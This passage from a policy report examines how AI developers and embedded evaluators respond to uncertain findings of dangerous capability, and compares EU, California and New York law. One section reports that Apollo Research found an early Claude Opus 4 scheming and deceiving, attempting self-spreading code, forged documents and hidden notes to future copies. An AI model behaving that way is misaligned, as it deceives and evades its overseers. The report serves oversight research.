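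Amodei considers the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Techtrenches.dev is less impressed, comparing it with the four months, from February to June, for which Anthropic had held back Mythos. It also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can verify when training starts. The objection is fair, but a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay.

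Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said the company might lengthen it. He has proposed legislation with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The 14-day wait addresses the danger behind the threshold more directly than the other measures, because it briefly stops a new model from helping to build its successor. But Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only the new model's advantage over the previous one for two weeks. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety research, and some research, such as work on a better method for training a model to follow instructions, could easily make the model both safer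 and more capable.

UNN reports that Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the general release of new ones. According to techtrenches.dev, the hold on releases covered some newer models and would last until the classifiers that detect misuse had improved. The hold might reduce the risk from hackers or terrorists, but it has little effect on the pace of research because Anthropic's own staff can still use unreleased models. The internal postponement is more relevant to the threshold because it kept a new model from at least some of the people whose work it could speed up.

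Anthropic also moved staff to safety and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

### Which measures the policy required

Amodei describes all these actions as "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes. This description is right on Anthropic's own account, because the company had not declared that it had crossed the threshold, so a crossing could not have obliged it to act.

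The measures nevertheless overlap with what Anthropic had planned to have in place by the time it crossed the threshold. It delayed pretraining largely to make its weights harder to steal, and it assigned more people to monitoring. Its policy could have required much of the same work if it had concluded in October that a crossing was more likely than not, or if it had still followed its old rule-out standard. Whether the security improvements were voluntary therefore depends on a finding that Anthropic called uncertain.

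The 14-day wait and the hold on general releases limit how quickly a new model can contribute to the next. They neither protect a model from theft nor help monitor what happens inside the company. By Rodriguez's account, Anthropic's plans for the threshold would not have called for either measure even if the company had established that the threshold had been crossed, so Anthropic went beyond those plans by adopting them.

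The order of events is only weak evidence about what prompted the delay. Anthropic disclosed the delay ten days before METR published anything, so it cannot have been a response to the published reports. But METR's researchers had been working with the company since August, and Anthropic had known for at least that long that it might have exceeded the factor of 2. Anthropic could have delayed because of that knowledge without saying so, in which case an uncertain finding did lead to a response. Amodei's explanation, that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, fits this possibility but does not confirm it.

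Whether Anthropic acted from obligation or by choice may make little difference to the security of its models over the winter, but it makes more difference to what happens next. If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, METR could have compared the new protections with those the policy called for and reported any that were missing. Because the measures are voluntary, Anthropic decides in January whether its security has improved enough to start training, and it can shorten or drop the 14-day wait without breaking its policy.

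## Outside evaluators who can advise but not compel

Anthropic decides for itself whether its protections are good enough, and outside evaluators have so far been able only to advise it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 a goal and put it in situations where deceiving people would help it succeed. According to Anthropic's system card, the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo wrote in spring 2025, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". The model had tried to write self-spreading software, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

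Anthropic did not dispute the findings. It had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and thought the early version followed harmful instructions too readily. It kept training the model, concluded from its own tests that it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version in May. The system card describes no second test by Apollo.

Anthropic did not strictly override the advice, because it never released the version that Apollo had tested. But Apollo's warning raised the question of whether the final model was still deceptive, and Anthropic answered it alone. The public learned of the advice from the system card, which came out with the model, so public criticism could not have influenced the release. A second test would have been an obvious precaution. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar assessment that Apollo later did for OpenAI, in July 2026, comparing GPT-5.6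 Sol with versions saved before its release.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. At the end of the month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, as NPR reports.

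An assessment does not commit a company to act on the results. The Accord also seems to require less than Altman had promised. OpenAI says its new programme supports its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

### Anthropic's agreements

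Anthropic gave METR the strongest rights. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to study the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

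Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them publicly as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November work on research acceleration, but this is weak evidence of how narrowly the company will interpret the new terms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the November work was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it.

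SecureBio has much weaker rights than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR, in the top tier, has employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

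SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but Anthropic could block SecureBio from publishing a finding that these risks are higher than the report claimed. Anthropic has good reason to check the review for dangerous details, but it could remove those without having power over the conclusions. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

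The terms for Accenture, a consulting firm, are the least clear. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave and test their safeguards. In September, Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", which would let the evaluators follow training, speak to staff and report incidents. But *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, published by ITPro, quotes the company saying the details were "still being worked out". A month later, according to NDTV, Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an earlier stage than METR's, with more limited access and publication rights.

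### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. They do different jobs, and none has an employee's general access.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
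| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | Its findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, to an unspecified extent | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

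Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI testing four of the company's claims, which Mowshowitz quotes: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This approach suits uncertain findings because Apollo can report that the evidence does not support a claim without having to prove that a model is dangerous. It will also list the questions it could not assess.

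OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

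METR can set its own priorities, but only within the run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its assessment would be "less expansive" than that proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

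People who know this work well criticized the restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

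OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It can also point to some progress, since Apollo's new terms are better than those METR and Redwood Research had earlier. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. CNA reports that OpenAI could also redact the public summary of the pilot review that METR and Redwood carried out over the summer, and that the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

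### What happens after a finding

The reported terms of these agreements cover access, redactions and publication. None of them obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to reply in writing to a finding, fix the problem, or delay training or a release. If METR again found it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed a threshold, Anthropic could ignore the finding without breaking the agreement, and would have to act only if its own safety framework required it.

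*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Software companies often get such a period when someone finds a security flaw, because publishing the flaw immediately would help attackers. But many findings about AI models would give attackers little help, such as a finding that a model may be deceptive or that a company's tests were inadequate. Delaying their publication mainly benefits the company, especially if it releases the model in the meantime.

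Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI comes closest to a duty to reply, since OpenAI must either confirm what an employee said or accept that Apollo may report its refusal. But this covers only whether the statement is accurate. OpenAI could confirm that its staff had seen a model hide its actions without explaining how the company planned to respond.

### Independence

Critics doubt that evaluators can be frank about companies they depend on. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and evaluators need the companies' cooperation to see unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

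METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR has disclosed that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some people who worked on one of its assessments had close personal relationships with company employees. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* adds that METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

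Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who previously worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed with those of company staff. METR raised commitments of about $71 million from donors in six months, so a company that cut off its access would hamper its work but not bankrupt it.

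Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter. They argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the leading AI companies and should accept no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

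Accenture appears to fail the first of those conditions. Anthropic seems to recognise the funding problem, since it wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which may help OpenAI's researchers but is a weak check on them.

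Independence matters especially when a finding is hedged. If METR writes that a crossing is "plausible", a reader needs to know whether the evidence was inconclusive or METR was softening a stronger conclusion to keep its access. Redactions make this hard to judge. The best evidence of METR's independence is that it publicly contradicted Anthropic in its reviews of the February and August risk reports, which an evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic probably wouldn't have done. But METR could be completely independent and still have no power to make Anthropic respond.

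### Whether publication is enough

Evaluators who cannot compel a company to act can still embarrass it, and some evidence suggests that this can prompt changes. After METR criticised the February risk report, Anthropic prepared changes to it. When METR published its November findings, McCandlish replied the same day and promised a report with new safety and security measures. No agreement required him to reply, but silence would have looked bad for a company that was about to list its shares and was calling for the industry to slow down.

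Public attention may also have improved the terms of evaluation. Days before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then gave up any veto over METR's findings. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open, but the timing does not prove that publicity was the reason.

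OpenAI is a counterexample. Altman had publicly promised employee-like access, so the company knew critics would compare the final terms with his words, and it still offered less. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses from the pilot review that affected its production safeguards, although the reviewers had not verified this. It had received their full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. If the fixes work, confidential advice probably deserves more credit than public pressure.

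Publication also works badly when a finding is uncertain or late. "Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, but the risk is low" is a hard message to rally people around, and a company can reasonably answer that the evidence is disputed. By the time the public hears of the problem, the company may have released the model or replaced it with a stronger one. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 was unusually blunt and reached Anthropic before the release, but the public did not know that Apollo had tested the model, so it could not press for a second test.

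A duty to reply would give evaluators more influence without giving them bank examiners' power to order changes. Before releasing a model, the company would have to state in writing whether it accepted a finding and what it would do about it, or why it would do nothing. The evaluator could publish that reply with its own assessment. This would suit hedged findings because the company would have to answer even if the evaluator could not prove that the model was dangerous. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to explain why it trusted its fix and why it had not asked Apollo to check it.

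Anthropic and OpenAI could add such a duty to their agreements now. But evaluators who need the companies' permission to see anything can't easily insist on it. Kokotajlo therefore wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

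## What the law requires when a finding is uncertain

Kokotajlo wants a law on outside evaluations, but a law could also specify what a developer must do when an evaluation is inconclusive. The European Union comes closest to this. Developers who follow its Code of Practice must determine that a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead, so uncertainty counts against release. California and New York mainly hold developers to the safety frameworks they wrote themselves, so the legal duty is unclear if the framework is unclear about uncertain findings.

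### "Possible" risks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks".

"Possible" is a very low standard of proof. A developer that cannot rule out a danger must not delay mitigation just because the danger is unproven. But Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a catastrophic harm may call for stronger safeguards than a minor one even if it is less likely.

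*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes in much more detail how developers can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Code binds neither companies nor courts. Still, the Code and guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces these rules, are together the most authoritative reading of the law until a court rules. The Commission has indicated that it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code.

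### What a signatory must show

Under the Code, a developer writes a framework that divides systemic risks into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. In it, the developer describes the safeguards each tier needs, estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, and sets acceptance criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. The developer chooses the tiers and criteria but has to justify them and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

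Before putting a model on the market, the developer must identify and analyse the systemic risks and determine whether they are acceptable. If the risks "are not determined to be acceptable", it must add safeguards and assess the model again. This wording places the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that cannot decide whether the risks are acceptable has not determined that they are, so it must act as if it had found them unacceptable. Under the Code's fourth commitment, the decision "whether or not to proceed" with development, internal use or release depends on the same determination.

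Signatories must also include a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, for tests that failed to draw out its full abilities, and for safeguards that people may get around. If a tier begins at a score of 80 on some test, and the developer thinks its testing may understate the model's score by up to 10 points, it would treat a score of 70 as reaching the tier. The Code gives no figure for the margin and requires only that it be appropriate to the risk.

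Two other provisions deal with doubt directly. Developers should use state-of-the-art methods to investigate a risk unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule it out. They must reassess their whole framework if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that it has become inadequate, for example because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle, but concludes from it only that developers should take current trends into account when they identify risks.

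The main weakness is that the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company with loose acceptance criteria could accept a risk on the same evidence that would lead a stricter company to stop. The full assessment is also due mainly before a model goes on the market. During development, the company can rely on lighter, often automated tests at points it chooses.

### METR's example framework

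METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the Code into specific rules. METR does not present the framework as an ideal, and wrote in a later version that it did not believe the framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took precautions because their models might have reached a dangerous level for biological weapons. In METR's example, a new model that performs about as well on similar biology tests is presumed to have reached the tier unless other evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. The developer therefore has to find better evidence if it wants to avoid the safeguards.

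A presumption like this is simple to apply, but it can restrict models that are not dangerous. Google eventually cleared Deep Think, but under METR's example, another model with the same scores would still need strong safeguards until its developer had produced comparable evidence. It seems reasonable to require classifiers and identity checks in the meantime, but not a long halt in training.

METR's example treats models that are only approaching a danger level more strictly than Google's framework does. If the assessment shows that the risks are unacceptable "or may soon be", the developer will not proceed with development, release or use until it has added enough safeguards. It will also restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market as necessary. Google's framework requires only an assessment and a response plan when a model reaches an early warning threshold.

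For AI research, METR's August 2025 version sets the threshold at a model that more than doubles the speed of machine learning researchers' work, or that can complete realistic projects of eight hours or more half the time. Anthropic would probably reach this threshold before its own, which concerns the company's overall progress. On Kwa's disputed estimate, Anthropic had reached METR's threshold by mid-2026. A governance board and an outside organisation would have to approve a safety case before the company used such a model internally.

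METR also mentions another kind of criterion, a limit on the risk itself. One published example is a 10% chance per year that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. A developer could apply this limit to an uncertain finding without first deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the developer estimates a 60% chance that the model can give such help, and a 25% yearly chance of damage if it can. The overall risk is 15%, which is over the limit. If the first estimate were 30%, the risk would be 7.5% and the developer could proceed. A real developer would struggle to estimate the yearly chance of damage from a capable model.

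### The Commission's powers

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The EU AI Act sets higher standards of proof for stronger interventions. If a panel of independent scientists has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can alert the AI Office, which can then evaluate the model. The Commission may request safeguards against a systemic risk if that evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission needs evidence for a concern to be "substantiated", but it does not have to establish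 that the model is dangerous.

A developer therefore has to act on weaker evidence than the Commission needs to intervene. A developer that ignores a credible but uncertain warning may already be in breach of Article 55 while the Commission still lacks grounds to request particular safeguards. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion.

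### California's reliance on developers' own rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenues above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law requires developers to describe how they approach certain tasks. These include "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities, which METR quotes in a later version of its example, and applying safeguards based on the results. The law does not forbid developers to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk, so the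 definition does not set a standard of proof for stopping a release. The developer decides where the thresholds lie, how much evidence is enough to show that a model has crossed them, and what happens next.

The state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer promises in its framework to apply protections whenever it cannot rule out a danger, as Anthropic did in 2025, the attorney general has a clear rule to enforce. But if the developer promises only that senior staff will weigh all the evidence, almost any decision they make after doing so will comply.

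Developers have a reason to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise exposes them to a lawsuit, while a loose one can satisfy the duty to publish without restricting them much. They can also keep their stricter promises out of the legally enforceable document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

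SB 53 places stronger requirements on what developers say about risk than on what they do about it. A developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model, and may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about that risk. So if a developer's evaluators concluded that a model had probably reached a threshold, the developer would risk breaking the law by telling the public that the model was below it. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could probably have relied on that exemption for the "not yet" in its August report, because its best estimate was below 2.

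The law also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it exists. An employee can therefore report an alarming but inconclusive result to the authorities, although the authorities cannot use SB 53 to stop the model's release.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if the release created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the final version dropped the prohibition and largely follows SB 53.

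From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The 72-hour deadline will rarely apply to uncertain findings, because a worrying test result is not normally an incident. As in California, whether a developer must act on an uncertain finding depends on the wording of its own framework.

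Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats publishing frameworks and system cards as already required by California and New York, and recommends that federal law add regular risk reports and independent evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook for the AI age* says the reports would be due at least every six months and developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. These additions would make it easier to find out that a company had doubts about a model, but would not determine what the company had to do about those doubts.

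### The "unreasonable risk" test in SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

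"Unreasonable risk" would have been a legal test independent of the developer's framework. In negligence cases, courts already judge whether people took reasonable care by considering how likely a harm was, how bad it would have been and how easily the defendant could have prevented it. This approach suits hedged findings. A 30% chance that a model could help build a weapon might be unreasonable if the developer could have added a classifier in two weeks, and reasonable if it had already taken every practical precaution.

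But developers would have had to guess where a court would draw the line, probably for years, because no court had applied the test to an AI model. Legislators also weakened the bill's burden of proof. Earlier drafts required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, and the final one required only "reasonable care". A developer could have met the final standard by acting sensibly, even if it could not show that its model was safe.

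The attorney general could have sued over violations that caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

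### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, in the second part of his essay on pacing AI, Dario Amodei proposed that a government agency should be able to stop a model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess the risks of training a model, using it internally and releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests. Companies that followed the new rules would still be liable for harm under existing law, and states could adopt stricter rules.

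HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, gives the most detailed account of the power to stop models. By its account, the government could block training, internal use or release if it found an "unacceptable risk", subject to a defined administrative process. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and matching safety requirements. It would then block models that exceeded a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if they posed no imminent danger. Amodei named the AI safety body at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a candidate for this agency.

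This would take the final decision away from the company, but "unacceptable" is no more precise about probability than "unreasonable". Whether a hedged finding could block a model would depend on how the agency wrote its thresholds. It would be enough if a threshold applied to models that "may have" reached a capability. If the threshold applied to models that "have" reached it, the agency would face the same dispute that Anthropic and METR had over the factor of 2.

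Amodei's proposed waiting period largely avoids this problem because it would apply to any significantly more capable new model, whether or not anyone had found it dangerous. For 60 to 90 days, the developer could not use the model to improve future models, and the agency could extend the period substantially. Evaluators would have time to study the model, and the developer could not shorten the wait by pointing out that the evidence was inconclusive. Somebody would still have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable, but that is easier to test than whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

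### Objections to the proposals

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, raise the most important objection for uncertain findings. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Companies would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

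They are right if the agency has to show that a model is dangerous before blocking it, because evaluators often could not provide that evidence. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, the same uncertainty would lead the agency to block it, and the agency might block many harmless models. Amodei's plan, as reported, leans towards the second approach by making developers meet safety requirements before they can proceed past a threshold. But the agency must first decide that a model has passed the threshold, and it is unclear who has the burden of proof for that decision.

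Others think the plan is too weak even if it works as intended. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules. Such a pause would not depend on findings about particular models, but it would also stop work on models that nobody considers dangerous.

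Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the one federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Almost no hedged finding in this report would have met that standard. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing a different aim. The Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, and an independent evaluator's assessment would support the request.

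Having to persuade a court would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would also take time and favour the side that benefits from delay. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock as saying that the Act gives the government much stronger powers to make rules and order emergency shutdowns. Bullock conceded that there could be a case for weaker powers if one feared that a president would use the stronger ones against an AI company he disliked.

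According to Freedom Bunker (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, raised a similar worry about Amodei's plan. He argued that Amodei had not explained how to keep the officials in check, and that established companies would end up writing the rules. The danger is greater when the law is vague about what justifies blocking a model. Every evaluation leaves some uncertainty, which an official could cite as an "unacceptable" risk. Clear thresholds, published reasons for each decision and a quick appeal would help.

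HotAir reproduces a criticism that Anthropic's draft bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although today's leading models use about a hundred times as many. That could bring in smaller companies whose models nobody suspects of being dangerous. HotAir also points out that the American law would not bind Chinese developers. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to address this with stricter export controls, which he thinks would preserve the American lead and allow companies to be careful.

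### The same finding under each set of rules

Suppose a developer's evaluators conclude that a new model has "probably" reached the threshold for helping novices make a known biological weapon. In its framework, the company promised stronger safeguards if "evaluations demonstrate" (the wording Amazon used) that a model has reached it. The safeguards will take another three months, but the company wants to release the model now.

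| Rules | Key words | Who decides | Effect of "probably" | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, for signatories | Risks "not determined to be acceptable" | The developer, with the Commission checking | No release until the safeguards make the risk acceptable | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, for other developers | "Possible systemic risks" | The developer, with the Commission checking | Some mitigation, of unspecified strength | The same |
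| California's SB 53 | The developer's own thresholds | The developer, and a court if the attorney general sues | Disclosure, and whatever the framework promises | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer's own thresholds | The developer, and a court if the attorney general sues | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Unreasonable risk" | A court | Probably no release without safeguards | Up to 10% of training computing costs, then 30% |
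| Amodei's proposal | "Unacceptable risk" | A government agency | A block, if the agency's threshold covers probable cases | The block itself |

In the EU, a signatory would have to wait or limit the release, for example by offering the model only to vetted customers. It could still argue that the risk was acceptable because very few novices would try to build a weapon, but would have to justify that argument to the AI Office and include a safety margin.

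In California, the company could release the model at once and argue that its framework covers only a demonstrated crossing of the threshold, not a probable one. The attorney general would have to persuade a court to read the framework differently. Even if the company lost, three months of revenue from a leading model could easily exceed the fine. The company would still have to summarise the finding, so customers and journalists would learn about it on release day.

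Under SB 1047, the word "demonstrate" would hardly have mattered, because a court would have considered the risk and the missing safeguards. Amodei's agency could do the same. His waiting period would not delay the public release, since it restricts only using a new model to build better ones.

A weaker finding would widen the differences. If the evaluators had written only that they "cannot rule out" that the model crossed the threshold, an EU signatory would still have to show that the risk was acceptable, and its safety margin might well place the model in the higher tier. Under SB 1047, the company would have had a much better chance of persuading a court that the risk was reasonable. In California today, if the company's framework required action only when evaluations "demonstrate" danger, it could release the model with little legal risk, provided it was honest about the uncertainty.

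## Other fields that require action before proof

US law requires banks and companies that sell household products such as toasters to respond to some dangers that nobody has proved, which gives them less freedom than AI developers have. Regulators, companies and courts have argued for decades about how much evidence should be enough to require action.

### Reporting a product that may be hazardous

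Firms that make, distribute or sell consumer products in the United States must report possible hazards to a federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The duty begins when a firm has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. For defects, both the evidence and the hazard can be uncertain, because the firm needs only reasonable support for concluding that the defect "could" create a substantial hazard. Under the commission's definition, whether a hazard is substantial depends on factors such as the pattern of the defect, the number of products sold and the severity of the risk.

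The firm must report "immediately", which means within 24 hours. If it is unclear whether the information is reportable, the firm may investigate first, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission allows no more than 10 days unless the firm can show that it reasonably needs longer. After that, the Commission assumes that the firm knows everything a diligent investigation would have found, so the firm gains nothing by not investigating. The firm can also report what it has without investigating first.

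The regulations of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2014) tell firms not to wait to report a hazard until they can establish it "to a certainty". They also say that a firm "need not admit, or may specifically deny" that its information supports the conclusion that the product is hazardous. Without this provision, lawyers would have good reason to advise a firm to wait for overwhelming evidence before reporting, since customers who were later injured could cite an early report as an admission.

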